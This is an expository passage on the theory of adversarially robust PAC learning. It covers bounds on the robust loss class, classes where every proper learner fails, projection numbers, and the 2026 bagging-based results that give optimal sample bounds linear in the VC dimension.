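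For neural networks, Yin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the robust complexity with a term of order r√(p/m), when the class limits only the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most that each layer can stretch a vector). The ordinary upper bound they compare it with depends only logarithmically on the dimension, but it assumes that a second norm of each layer is also limited. The two results therefore concern different classes, which may explain part of the contrast.

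### Balls with finitely many points

Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022) showed in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* that, for any class, v is at most of order d·log k if no ball contains more than k points. Their 2018 analysis needed a sample roughly linear in k, according to Montasser and colleagues.

The proof counts labellings. Suppose the robust loss class shatters n examples, so that all 2ⁿ loss patterns occur. The n balls contain at most nk points altogether, and the labels that h gives to those points determine its whole loss pattern. Two classifiers with different loss patterns must therefore label the nk points differently, which means H produces at least 2ⁿ labellings of them. But by the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (eN/d)^d labellings of N points, for N at least d. Hence

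2ⁿ ≤ (e·n·k/d)^d, or n/d ≤ log₂(e·k·n/d).

The right-hand side grows only logarithmically in n/d, so n/d is at most of order log k (for k ≥ 2). Bhattacharjee and colleagues use the same argument with a cruder form of the lemma and get d·log(dk).

For bit strings of length 100 under the Hamming distance, a ball of radius 2 contains its centre, 100 strings with one flipped bit and 4,950 with two, or 5,051 in all. The last column below comes from solving the inequality numerically.

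| Radius r | Points per ball, k | log₂ k | Upper bound on v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | about 3d |
| 1 | 101 | 6.7 | about 12d |
| 2 | 5,051 | 12.3 | about 18d |
| 5 | 79,375,496 | 26.2 | about 33d |

Increasing the radius from 2 to 5 makes the ball almost 16,000 times larger but only about doubles log₂ k. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring δ and the constants, (d·log₂ k)/ε² is about 1.2 million examples at radius 2 and 2.6 million at radius 5, compared with 100,000 without an adversary.

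These upper bounds can be far too high. At r = 0 the bound is 3d, but the true value is d. For finite classes, v is also at most log₂ of the number of classifiers, because 2ᵛ loss patterns require at least 2ᵛ classifiers. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ monotone conjunctions on 100 bits, so v is at most 100 at every radius. Their VC dimension is also 100, and counting labellings gives a bound of about 1,800 at radius 2.

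At the largest radii the count fails completely. At r = 100 every ball is the whole space, so any classifier that uses both labels has loss 1 on every example, and v is at most 1 for every class. At r = 99 each ball leaves out only the string opposite its centre. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) proves that v is at most 2 at this radius for the exact-in-the-ball loss, and the same limit holds for the standard loss. To see why, suppose the class shattered three examples with label 1. Some classifier would be robustly right on two of them and wrong on the third. But being right on two means giving label 1 to everything outside each of two balls' missing points, hence to the whole space, and then the third example is right as well. (If the labels differ, no classifier is robustly right on all three.)

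For images, the bound is finite but of little use. At radius 8/255, each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, so k can reach 17³⁰⁷², which makes log₂ k about 12,557. If pixel values can be any real number, k is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, even though half-spaces still have v = p + 1.

The counting argument also applies when each robust error is treated as an ordinary error, a point in the margin area, or both. Let D be the sum of d and the VC dimension of the class of margin areas. The patterns of errors and margin points together determine the loss pattern, so v is at most of order D·log D. Ashtiani and colleagues concluded that H has a proper learner whenever D is finite, using a sample of order (D log D + log(1/δ))/ε². Labelled examples can also be used to estimate how much the error set and the margin area overlap, which cannot be determined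 from their probabilities alone.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues extended the count to perturbation sets that are unions of up to k balls of radius r. The dimension for these unions is at most of order v·log(vk), where v is the dimension for single balls. For example, if an attacker can rotate or mirror an image in one of eight ways and then alter it within radius r, each perturbation set is a union of up to eight balls. RERM can still learn half-spaces against this attacker, even though each perturbation set is infinite.

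### When the robust loss class is much larger than the class

The factor log k is sometimes unavoidable in a bound on v. Cullina and colleagues studied the classifiers that give label 1 to a single point of the p-dimensional integer grid, with max-norm balls of radius 1. This class has d = 1, but v is at least p. Each ball contains k = 3ᵖ grid points, so v is at least log₃ k, which matches the upper bound up to a constant factor. Improper learners can still avoid this factor in the number of examples they need, because they do not have to rely on uniform convergence over the robust loss class.

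As p grows, v grows without limit while d stays at 1, so no function of d alone can bound v. Montasser and colleagues found the same gap for other balls, using classifiers that differ only at well-chosen points inside them. Uniform convergence can therefore fail for a class that is easy to learn without an adversary. RERM then loses its guarantee, but this doesn't by itself prove that RERM fails, let alone that every learner does.

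## Why can learning fail if the output must belong to the class?

No proper learner can robustly learn the class of VC dimension 1 that Montasser and colleagues constructed, even in the realizable setting. Their theorem covers every method that outputs a member of the class, including RERM with any rule for breaking ties.

The proof uses an unusual class, but the perturbation sets are ordinary balls of one fixed radius r > 0 in p-dimensional space with a metric.

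### A class built from private points

Let x₁, …, xₙ be centres far enough apart that the balls of radius r around them are disjoint. The class has one classifier h_b for each string b of n bits. For each i where the i-th bit of b is 1, h_b gives label 0 to one point in the ball around xᵢ, other than the centre. It gives label 1 to everything else. Different strings use different points, so no two classifiers give label 0 to the same point.

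Here is the case of two balls and four classifiers, on the real line with r = 1 and centres at 0 and 10.

| Classifier | Points with label 0 | Robust loss on (0, 1) | Robust loss on (10, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀₀ | none | 0 | 0 |
| h₁₀ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| h₀₁ | 10.5 | 0 | 1 |
| h₁₁ | 0.7 and 10.7 | 1 | 1 |

All four classifiers label both centres 1, so without an adversary they have the same loss on these examples. With the adversary, all four loss patterns occur, so the robust loss class shatters the two examples. For n balls, the robust loss of h_b on (xᵢ, 1) is the i-th bit of b, so all 2ⁿ patterns occur and v is at least n.

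The VC dimension of the class is nevertheless 1. Shattering two points requires one classifier that labels them 0 and 0 and another that labels them 0 and 1, so at least two classifiers must label the first point 0. In this class, no point is labeled 0 by more than one classifier.

### A learner that has to guess

A large v removes RERM's guarantee, but a proper learner could still output h₀₀…₀, which is robust in every ball. To exclude that classifier, Montasser and colleagues take 3m centres for a given m and keep only the classifiers whose bit strings contain exactly m ones. There are C(3m, m) of these, the number of ways to choose m of the 3m centres. Each is robustly wrong at m centres and robustly right at the other 2m.

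Now choose 2m of the centres at random and keep the choice secret from the learner. The distribution D is uniform on these 2m centres, and every label is 1. The problem is realizable, because one classifier has all its private points in the m balls that D never uses. The learner sees m examples and must output a member of the class:

1. Whatever it outputs is robustly wrong at m of the 3m centres. Errors at centres in the sample certainly count, so it does best to put all m errors at centres it has not seen.
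2. If the sample contains m different centres, 2m are unseen, and D uses m of those. An unseen centre therefore belongs to D with probability 1/2. (If the sample contains repeats, the probability is higher.)
3. On average, at least m/2 of the errors fall on centres that D uses. Each of these has probability 1/(2m), so the expected robust risk is at least 1/4.
4. This is an average over the secret choices, so for at least one choice the learner's expected robust risk is at least 1/4. If the risk exceeded 1/8 with probability below 1/7, its mean would be less than 1/7 + (6/7)·(1/8) = 1/4. So it exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

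With m = 1 there are three centres and three classifiers, each wrong at one centre. The learner sees one of the two centres that D uses and has to place its error at one of the other two. Half the time it picks the other centre that D uses and has a robust risk of 1/2.

The figures 1/7 and 1/8 come from a crude averaging step. At m = 100, even the best proper learner almost always has a robust risk near 0.27.

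The learner knows the class, the radius and every private point, but not which centres D uses. The labels give no information about this because they are all 1. The classifier that labels everything 1 would be perfect for every choice of centres, so an improper learner can simply output it for these distributions.

Without an adversary, this couldn't happen at VC dimension 1. If, for every choice of m out of 3m points, some member of a class errs on exactly those m points, then the class shatters m of the 3m points. Its VC dimension is therefore at least m, so it is unsurprising that m examples are too few.

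In this construction, each ball must contain C(3m − 1, m − 1) private points, which is about 10 million for m = 10. If balls contain only k points, m can therefore grow only like log k. Montasser and colleagues conclude that the sample size for proper learners must sometimes include a factor of at least log k, whatever the VC dimension. The sufficient sample size for RERM in the previous section has the same factor.

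### One class for all sample sizes

For any fixed m, RERM succeeds with (1.91m + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, because the class is finite, with fewer than 6.75ᵐ members, and the realizable-setting bound for finite classes also holds for robust error. To prove that no sample size is enough, Montasser and colleagues needed a single class that includes the hard cases for every m.

The proof places the constructions side by side. Block m has 3m centres and its own classifiers, and the balls of all blocks are disjoint. Each classifier also gives label 0 to the centres of every other block, so choosing a classifier from the wrong block results in a robust risk of 1. In a plain union of the classes, a classifier from block 5 would label everything in block 3 with 1 and be perfect there.

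The VC dimension of the joined class is still 1:

- A private point still gets label 0 from only one classifier, so the class can't shatter a pair that contains one.
- Two centres in the same block always get the same label.
- Two centres in different blocks never both get label 1.
- Every other point always gets label 1.

For every proper learner and every m, there is a distribution on block m for which the learner's output after m examples has robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. So no finite number of examples suffices for ε = 1/8 and any δ below 1/7.

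The bad distribution depends on m, so the theorem doesn't rule out a proper learner that succeeds on each fixed distribution given enough examples. The joined class is countable, so a proper learner can list its members and output the first one that makes no robust errors on the sample. On any fixed distribution for which some member has zero robust risk, this learner's robust risk eventually falls below any ε. But the number of examples it needs depends on how far down the list that member is, which isn't known in advance. PAC learning requires a single number of examples that works for all distributions.

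### Does the failure depend on isolated points?

Proper learning can fail even when an error counts only if the classifier mislabels more than a fraction ρ of the ball's volume. This loss ignores errors at single isolated points, which real classifiers rarely make and a real attacker might never find. In *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) constructed, for every 0 ≤ ρ < 1, a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under this loss. Their perturbation sets are balls in a standard norm.

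Their classifiers have private regions instead of private points. In each ball, all classifiers mislabel a common region that fills exactly a fraction ρ of the ball. This share is still within the limit, but a classifier that also mislabels a small private region exceeds it. With ρ = 0.1, the loss jumps from 0 to 1 when the mislabelled share rises above 10%. The private regions hardly affect a loss that rises gradually with the mislabelled share. Raman and colleagues showed that minimising such a loss on the sample is enough to learn every class of finite VC dimension. The difficulty therefore comes from the sharp cutoff rather than from errors of zero volume.

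Ashtiani and colleagues proved that, for balls in Euclidean space, proper learning can also fail when the learner only has to compete with the best classifier for a slightly larger radius.

All these classes were constructed only to make proper learners fail. Montasser and colleagues left open whether the same gap occurs for classes of practical interest, such as neural networks of a given architecture.

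### Bounded half-spaces

Bhattacharjee and colleagues study the opposite case, a natural class (bounded half-spaces) with peculiar perturbation sets. Let W be the greatest distance allowed between a half-space's boundary and the origin. They compare this limit to regularisation, which restrains a classifier's parameters and is common in practical training.

The boundary of every classifier in the class cuts a sphere around the origin with radius slightly larger than W, so every classifier labels some point of the sphere 1. A half-space whose boundary is at distance exactly W from the origin can be oriented so that it labels only a small cap of the sphere 1. As the sphere's radius approaches W, the caps shrink and more of them fit on the sphere without overlapping. In the plane, with W = 1 and a circle of radius 1.01, 22 caps fit.

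The construction divides the sphere into C(3m, m) pieces, each containing one cap, and matches each piece with a different group of m examples out of 3m. Each example's perturbation set is the union of the pieces whose groups include that example, which is a third of all the pieces. Every example has label 0.

Any classifier the learner outputs assigns the label 1 to some point of the sphere, and the adversary can move all m examples of the matching group to that point. For each group, some classifier errs on that group and on no other example. Both conditions also hold with private points, so a uniform distribution on a secret set of 2m examples again gives a robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a sphere of a different radius for each m, so that learning fails at every sample size with a single family of perturbation sets.

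For m = 1 in the plane, the construction is a circle cut into three arcs. Each of three examples can move anywhere in its own arc, and every half-plane in the class assigns the label 1 to part of at least one arc.

When the perturbation sets are norm balls, RERM learns the same class. The result of Cullina and colleagues for all half-spaces also applies to this class, because removing classifiers from a class cannot increase v. A ball only shifts a half-space's threshold, whereas the patchwork sets can link a small patch of the sphere to any group of m examples.

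### Projecting a vote back into the class

In both constructions, the classifier that fits the data best is just outside the class, and a majority vote of the class's members would produce it. For any three different classifiers from one block of the 2019 class, no private point gets label 0 from more than one of them, so their majority vote gives every point in that block label 1. A proper learner can't output this vote, but in other classes it may find a member close enough to it.

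The projection number measures how closely members of a class H can match the majority votes of other members. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for learning without an adversary. It is the smallest whole number κ ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of members of H, repeats allowed, some member of H agrees with their majority vote at every point where fewer than a fraction 1/κ of them dissent.

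For thresholds, κ = 2, because a median threshold agrees with the majority wherever there is one. For intervals, 2 is too small, because no interval matches the majority of [0, 3], [0, 1] and [2, 3] in the earlier example. At every point of [0, 3], exactly one of these three intervals disagrees with the majority. With κ = 3, the chosen interval therefore only has to agree with the majority outside [0, 3], which any interval inside [0, 3] does.

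For half-spaces in p dimensions, Bousquet and colleagues found κ = p + 2. This is enough for finitely many points if, at each point, fewer than 1/(p + 2) of the voting half-spaces disagree with the majority. For any p + 2 of the points, the voters that disagree at one or more of them are then fewer than all the voters, so at least one half-space agrees with the majority at all p + 2. Whenever no half-space fits a finite set of labelled points, the set contains p + 2 points that no half-space fits. Since there are no such p + 2 points here, one half-space fits the majority labels on the whole set.

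Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that, in the realizable setting, a proper learner needs at most on the order of

(κ·d·log κ + log(1/δ))/ε

examples, whatever the perturbation sets. Even without an adversary, this improves on the bound of Bousquet and colleagues, which had κ² in place of κ and also multiplied log(1/δ) by it.

The learner runs RERM on every subset of the sample, which gives 2ᵐ classifiers. It then outputs a member of H that agrees with their majority wherever fewer than 1/κ of them disagree. If the learner is run without one example (xᵢ, yᵢ) and its output errs at some point zᵢ in the perturbation set of xᵢ, then at least 1/κ of its classifiers must also err at zᵢ. Otherwise the majority would be correct at zᵢ and the output would have to agree with it. But a classifier trained on a subset that contains the example is correct on the whole perturbation set. So a classifier that errs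 at zᵢ must have been trained on a subset without the example.

Suppose q of the m examples have such a point. Half of all subsets omit a given example, so on average a classifier errs at no fewer than q/(2κ) of the q points. Any particular pattern with s errors can come from at most one in 2ˢ subsets, since all s examples must be missing. Many different patterns are therefore needed to account for all the subsets. But by the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, H produces at most (eq/d)^d patterns on the q points, for q at least d. Comparing the two counts gives

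2^(q/(4κ)) ≤ 4κ·(eq/d)^d,

which limits q to the order of κ·d·log κ. A fresh test point is in the same position as an example left out of the sample, so the expected robust risk is about q/m at most. To get a guarantee with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri build a collection of such classifiers, draw on the order of log(1/δ) of them at random, and use further examples to choose the best.

For the class of all half-spaces, this gives a proper learner that uses on the order of (p² log p + log(1/δ))/ε examples for any perturbation sets, including the patchwork ones. This is consistent with the result for bounded half-spaces, because the limit W excludes half-spaces whose boundary lies beyond the sphere. Such a half-space labels the whole sphere 0 and is robust on every example. Without such half-spaces, κ is infinite, because the majority vote of many classifiers with disjoint caps labels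 the whole sphere 0 and no bounded half-space does.

RERM can still fail for the class of all half-spaces under the patchwork sets. It may choose a half-space that errs only on unseen examples, because such a half-space has no robust errors on the sample. The learner has to select carefully among the classifiers that fit the sample, and it uses the vote to do so.

The 2019 class can similarly be made properly learnable by adding classifiers to it. The additions are one classifier for each block, which gives label 0 only to the centres of the other blocks, and a single classifier that gives label 0 to all centres and nothing else. The VC dimension remains 1, but κ falls from infinity to 2, so a proper learner needs only on the order of (1 + log(1/δ))/ε examples.

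A finite projection number is sufficient for proper learning but not necessary, and the bound it gives can be far too high. A single block with m = 10 has κ = C(30, 10), about 30 million, yet by the bound for finite classes, RERM needs at most about 2,200 examples to reach a robust risk of 1% with 99% confidence. For half-spaces under norm balls, the RERM bound from the previous section, with v = p + 1, is also lower unless ε is extremely small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues left open which combinations of class and perturbation sets have a proper learner. The projection number alone cannot determine this because it depends only on the class. For bounded half-spaces, it is infinite both under balls, where RERM succeeds, and under the patchwork sets, where every proper learner fails.

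## How many examples suffice if any classifier may be output?

A learner that may output any classifier can output a majority vote directly, without projecting it back into the class. In 2019 Montasser and colleagues proved that such a learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension d, whatever the perturbation sets, but their bound on the number of examples could be exponential in d. Two papers from August and September 2026 replaced it with a bound that is linear in d and optimal up to a constant factor.

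### The compression bound of 2019

In the realizable setting, the 2019 bound on the number of examples is, up to a constant factor,

(d·d*/ε)·log(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε.

Here d* is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of points and classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers that the points shatter. Points shatter a set of classifiers if, for every way of assigning a label to each classifier in the set, there is a point to which the classifiers give exactly those labels.

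The proof uses sample compression. Suppose that n of the m training examples determine the learner's output, so that anyone who had those n examples could reconstruct it. The other m − n examples then work like a fresh test set. For a fixed choice of n examples, a reconstructed classifier with robust risk above ε makes no robust errors on the rest with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−n). There are at most mⁿ ways to choose the n examples. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every reconstructed classifier that makes no robust errors on the sample has robust risk at most

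(n·ln m + ln(1/δ))/(m − n).

For example, if 20 out of 10,000 examples determine such a classifier, its robust risk is at most 1.9% with 99% confidence.

Montasser and colleagues construct a classifier of this kind in six steps:

1. **Train.** Run RERM on every group of about d training examples (up to a constant factor). This gives a finite pool of classifiers from H.
2. **Inflate.** Replace each training point by its whole ball, and give every point of the ball the training point's label. A classifier that makes no ordinary errors on this inflated set makes no robust errors on the sample.
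3. **Discretise.** The inflated set may be infinite, but the pool is finite. If all classifiers in the pool agree in how they label two points with the same label, keep only one of the two. By the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma with the roles swapped, a pool of N classifiers leaves at most on the order of (eN/d*)^d* points.
4. **Boost.** For any weighting of the remaining points, some classifier in the pool errs on less than a third of the weight. The boosting algorithm picks such a classifier, raises the relative weight of the points it got wrong, and repeats. In the end, at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are right at every point.
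5. **Thin out.** Boosting may choose many classifiers, but a random selection of about d* of them changes the share of correct votes by less than 1/18 at every point at once. Since 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2, the majority is still right everywhere.
6. **Compress.** The final vote has about d* voters, and about d examples determine each of them. So n is of order d·d*.

The boosting step requires the pool to always contain a good enough classifier. By ordinary learning theory, we can choose about d of the remaining points so that any classifier in H that is correct on all of them errs on less than a third of the weight. Each chosen point lies in the ball around some training point. Running RERM on those training examples returns a classifier that is correct on their entire balls, and therefore on the chosen points.

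### How large the dual dimension can be

Patrick Assouad proved in 1983 that d* is at most 2^(d+1) − 1. Otherwise, the points would shatter some set of 2^(d+1) classifiers, and we could name each of these classifiers by a different string of d + 1 bits. For every position j, there would be a point that each classifier labels with the j-th bit of its name. The classifiers would label these d + 1 points in every possible way, so the VC dimension would be at least d + 1.

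Some classes reach the limit. In an example from Montasser (2026), the class has many classifiers, and at each point at most 2^d − 1 of them disagree with all the others. For every group of this size, there is a point where the group outputs one label and all the other classifiers output the opposite label, and another point where the labels are swapped.

For d = 1, this means that at most one classifier disagrees with the others at each point. The class cannot shatter two points, because that takes four classifiers that split two against two at both points. In any assignment of labels to three classifiers, at most one label differs from the other two, so some point gives the classifiers those labels. Hence d* = 3.

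Natural classes usually have a much smaller d*. For half-spaces in p dimensions, d* = p, because n flat boundaries can cut the space into 2ⁿ regions only if n is at most p. For example, three lines cut the plane into at most seven regions. Since d = p + 1, the product d·d* is d(d − 1).

| d | Largest possible d* | Largest possible d·d* | d·d* for half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 14 | 2 |
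| 5 | 63 | 315 | 20 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 90 |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | 41,943,020 | 380 |

The 2026 bound replaces the product with d. For d = 10, it has a factor of 10 where the old bound could have 20,470. With ε = 0.01, and ignoring δ and the constants, the 2026 bound gives 1,000 examples, while the old bound, which also has a logarithmic factor, could give about 30 million.

Montasser and colleagues asked in 2019 whether a linear dependence on d was possible. They suggested that either a new analysis of their learner or a different improper learner might achieve it, and mentioned bagging as one to consider.

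### Why a vote succeeds where one minimiser fails

Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains the same method on many random selections from the sample and combines the resulting classifiers by vote. Both 2026 papers apply it to RERM. Montasser draws each selection with replacement, called a bootstrap sample. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep each example with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and call this binomial bagging. The exact form of binomial bagging uses all 2ᵐ subsets of the sample, as does their proper learner in the previous section. Hanneke and Shaeiri worked independently of Montasser, and all three used AI models to develop their proofs.

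In ordinary learning, voting only removes a logarithmic factor. *Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) proves that a majority vote of three ERM classifiers has an expected risk of the optimal order, which a single ERM classifier cannot guarantee. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) extends this to the optimal bound with probability 1 − δ. Voting matters much more in robust learning, because a single RERM may have a large robust risk at every sample size.

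The reason is that classifiers can err at different points of the same ball. Suppose RERM produces many classifiers from different samples, and all of them are tested on one example (x, y). Even if 100% of them err somewhere in B(x, r), the share that err at any single point can be close to zero. A majority vote errs at a point only if at least half of the classifiers err there.

The previous section's class with private points shows how this works. Take m examples from one block of that class, and suppose some classifier is robust on all of them. Leave out one example, run RERM on every subset of the rest, and let the resulting classifiers vote. Suppose the vote is wrong at some point z in the ball around the left-out example.

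At least half of these subsets then produce a classifier that labels z as 0. They make up at least a quarter of all 2ᵐ subsets of the full sample, and they all produce the same classifier, because only one in the block labels z as 0. At most four classifiers can each come from at least a quarter of the subsets. Each of these classifiers is robustly wrong on at most two of the m examples, because a subset that produces it must omit every example on which it is wrong, and only one subset in eight omits three given examples. So the vote errs on at most 4 · 2 = 8 of the m left-out examples.

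A fresh test example can be treated as a left-out one, so the expected robust risk of the vote after m examples is at most 8/(m + 1). For m = 799, this bound is 1%. In the block built to make proper learners fail with 799 examples, each such learner has an expected robust risk of at least 1/4 on some distribution.

### The general bound: at most 60d errors

Hanneke and Shaeiri proved a bound of this kind for every class. Take any m examples on which some member of H makes no robust errors. For each subset A of them, RERM outputs a classifier h_A that makes no robust errors on A. For each example i, let the classifiers from the 2^(m−1) subsets without i vote. This vote makes a robust error on i for at most 60d of the m examples, however large m is.

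The proof compares the same two counts as the bound for proper learners in the previous section, but with 1/2 in place of 1/κ and with explicit constants:

1. **Fix a witness for each error.** For each of the q errors, choose a point zᵢ in B(xᵢ, r) that the vote without example i mislabels.
2. **Count the errors at the witnesses.** At least half of the subsets without i, and so at least a quarter of all subsets, produce a classifier that errs at zᵢ. On average, h_A therefore errs at no fewer than q/4 of the q witnesses.
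3. **Find the subsets with many errors.** Let g be the share of subsets whose classifier errs at q/5 or more witnesses. The average number of errors is at most g·q + (1 − g)·q/5. Since it is also at least q/4, g must be at least 1/16.
4. **Apply Sauer's lemma.** The members of H produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of errors on the q witnesses (for q at least d; otherwise there is nothing to prove). So at least one pattern with q/5 or more errors comes from a share of at least 1/(16·(eq/d)^d) of all subsets.
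5. **Show that no such pattern can be common.** As before, h_A can err at zᵢ only if A omits example i. All subsets that produce the pattern therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most a share of 2^(−q/5) of the subsets do so.
6. **Compare the two shares.** Together they give 2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d.

Substituting q = xd and taking d-th roots gives 2^(x/5) ≤ 16^(1/d)·e·x, and the right-hand side is at most 16ex. At x = 60, the left-hand side is 4,096 and 16ex is about 2,610. For larger x, the left-hand side grows faster than 16ex, so x must be below 60.

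The constant 60 comes from the case d = 1. For d = 10 the inequality fails at x = 35, so there are at most 350 errors instead of 600. Without an adversary, a method by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth makes at most d errors on left-out examples. The two guarantees therefore differ by a factor of at most 60, and it is unclear how much of this factor is an artefact of the counting.

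The proof uses only two facts about the balls, that an error must occur somewhere in the ball and that a classifier trained on an example must be right on that example's whole ball. Both hold for any perturbation sets, so the proof doesn't require a metric or a radius.

### From the average to a guarantee with probability 1 − δ

The expected robust risk after m examples is at most 60d/(m + 1). Markov's inequality turns this into a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, but the bound is larger by a factor of 1/δ, which is 100 for 99% confidence. Both papers replace this factor with an added term of order log(1/δ), using a technique that Ishaq Aden-Ali and co-workers published in 2023.

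Let f_t be the vote that the learner gets from the first t examples, for every t from m/4 to m − 1. Test each f_t on example t + 1. We can look at these tests in two directions:

- **Forwards:** f_t does not depend on example t + 1, so its loss there is an unbiased estimate of its robust risk.
- **Backwards:** suppose we know the first t + 1 examples but not their order. Each is equally likely to have come last, so by the leave-one-out bound the probability of an error is at most 60d/(t + 1).

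These probabilities sum to at most 60d·ln 4, or about 83d, which bounds the expected number of errors in 3m/4 tests. Concentration inequalities for martingales, which allow each term to depend on the earlier ones, limit the deviations in both directions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average robust risk of the f_t is at most of order (d + log(1/δ))/m.

The learner doesn't know which f_t are good, so it outputs their majority vote. If the vote errs at some point in a ball, at least half of the f_t err at that point. The vote's robust risk is therefore at most twice the average robust risk of the f_t, and on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples suffice.

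### Montasser's proof with squares

Montasser's proof starts from a fact about ordinary learning. Let P(x) be the probability that a learner with no errors on its random sample of size m mislabels x. The average of P(x) is the expected risk, which can be of order (d/m)·log(m/d) for some ERMs, but the average of P(x)² is only of order d/m. Montasser takes this second bound from the work on majority votes of three classifiers. Such a vote errs only if at least two of its members do, and P(x)² is the probability that two classifiers trained on independent samples both mislabel x.

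To extend the bound to balls, let φ be a rule that moves each point x to a point φ(x) in B(x, r). For any fixed φ, classifying φ(x) is an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most d. RERM makes no errors on its sample in this problem, because it correctly labels every point in the ball around each example. The bound on the average square therefore holds for every φ.

Now let φ(x) be the point of the ball that the largest share of possible RERM outputs mislabel, or a point whose share is arbitrarily close to the supremum if no point attains it. Let a(x) be this share. The average of a(x)² is still at most c·d/m for some constant c, so a(x) is at least 1/2 with probability at most 4c·d/m. Wherever a(x) is below 1/2, a majority vote over the RERM outputs from all possible samples is robust.

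This choice of φ is allowed because it depends on the distribution D and the learning method, but not on any particular sample. An adversary who faces a single trained classifier can pick the worst point for that classifier, which may change from sample to sample. No fixed rule can do this, so the argument does not apply to a single RERM.

The learner has only one sample, so it draws new samples from that one with replacement. A new sample of m − 1 draws from the m original examples misses any given example with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%. We can therefore compare votes with and without a given example, and the number of errors on left-out examples is again at most of order d. The step to high probability is the same as before.

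A vote over all bootstrap samples would be too large to compute, but a vote over a random selection of order d* + log(1/δ) of them approximates the full vote at every point at once. So d* still affects the number of calls to RERM. In the 2019 proof, each extra voter also made the output depend on about d more examples, which weakened the compression bound. In the new proofs, extra voters add computing time but don't require more data.

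### The agnostic setting

When no member of H is robust on the whole sample, RERM may make robust errors even on its training examples. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues handled this case by reducing it to the realizable setting. Their learner finds the largest subset of the sample on which some member of H makes no robust errors, then boosts a learner for the realizable setting on that subset. The resulting vote makes no more robust errors on the full sample than the best member of H.

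With bagging as the realizable learner, Montasser obtained a robust risk of at most opt(r) plus a term of order

√((d·log² m + log(1/δ))/m).

The two logarithms come from compression. The realizable learner only has to reach a robust risk of 1/3, for which about d examples are enough. Boosting runs this learner about log m times, and the union bound over which of the m examples are chosen adds another factor of log m. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, again ignoring δ and the constants, this takes about 30 million examples, compared with 100,000 for the optimal rate.

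Hanneke and Shaeiri reached the optimal rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust risk of their learner exceeds opt(r) by at most a constant times

√(opt(r)·(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m.

This is the optimal bound of Mathiasen and colleagues for ordinary learning, with opt(r) in place of opt. It implies that on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples always suffice, and far fewer are enough if opt(r) is small. Ignoring the δ term and constants, for d = 10 and ε = 0.01 the formula gives about 3,000 examples when opt(r) = 0.02 and 51,000 when opt(r) = 0.5.

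The proof again leaves out one example at a time. Let aᵢ be the largest share of the classifiers trained without example i that err at the same point zᵢ of its ball. Let M be the smallest number of robust errors that any member of H makes on the sample. Now draw a random subset A that keeps each example with probability 1/2, and compare the errors of h_A at the points zᵢ on kept and omitted examples:

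- On the kept examples, h_A makes at most M/2 errors on average. It does at least as well on A as the classifier with M errors on the full sample, and on average half of those M errors fall in A.
- On an omitted example, h_A errs at zᵢ with probability aᵢ. Since half of the examples are omitted on average, the expected number of errors is half the sum of the aᵢ.
- The difference between the two counts measures how well the errors of h_A match the random pattern of omitted and kept examples. Rademacher complexity measures the same kind of fit to random signs, and for a class of VC dimension d the difference is on average at most of order √(dm).

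Together these give Σaᵢ ≤ M + (a term of order √(dm)). Dividing by m shows that the average of the aᵢ is at most the best robust error rate on the sample plus a term of order √(d/m), which is the agnostic rate.

The learner must still turn the shares into labels. It gives x the label 1 if at least a fraction u of the classifiers do so, and it learns u from the data. If u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability of a robust error on example i is exactly aᵢ, so at least one threshold has an error no higher than the average of the aᵢ. A simple majority vote would only guarantee a robust risk of about 2·opt(r), because it can err on every example with aᵢ ≥ 1/2, and there may be as many as 2Σaᵢ of these.

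The learner looks for a good threshold u on a held-out part of the sample, about a third of it. Learning u takes little data because each example reduces to a single number. For an example with label 0, this number is the highest share of votes for label 1 anywhere in its ball, and for an example with label 1, it is the lowest. The task is then to learn a threshold on the real line, a class of VC dimension 1.

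To get the sharper bound with opt(r) under the square root, Hanneke and Shaeiri subtract a small amount α from each aᵢ and ignore the examples where nothing is left. If n examples remain, the random-fit term is of order √(dn) and the subtracted amounts total αn, so the term exceeds that total by at most order d/α, whatever n is. They choose α at the end of the proof to balance the errors, and the learner never uses it.

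Minimising the error on the sample (ERM) can also fail for partial concept classes, although the optimal rate stays the same. Classifiers in these classes may leave some points without a label, which always counts as an error. In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, Zou (2026) constructed another learner that needs only on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples.

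### The radius drops out of the upper bound

For balls in a metric space, the new bounds do not include the radius r or the number of points in a ball. They also no longer depend on the dimension p of the space, except where p affects d, as it does for half-spaces.

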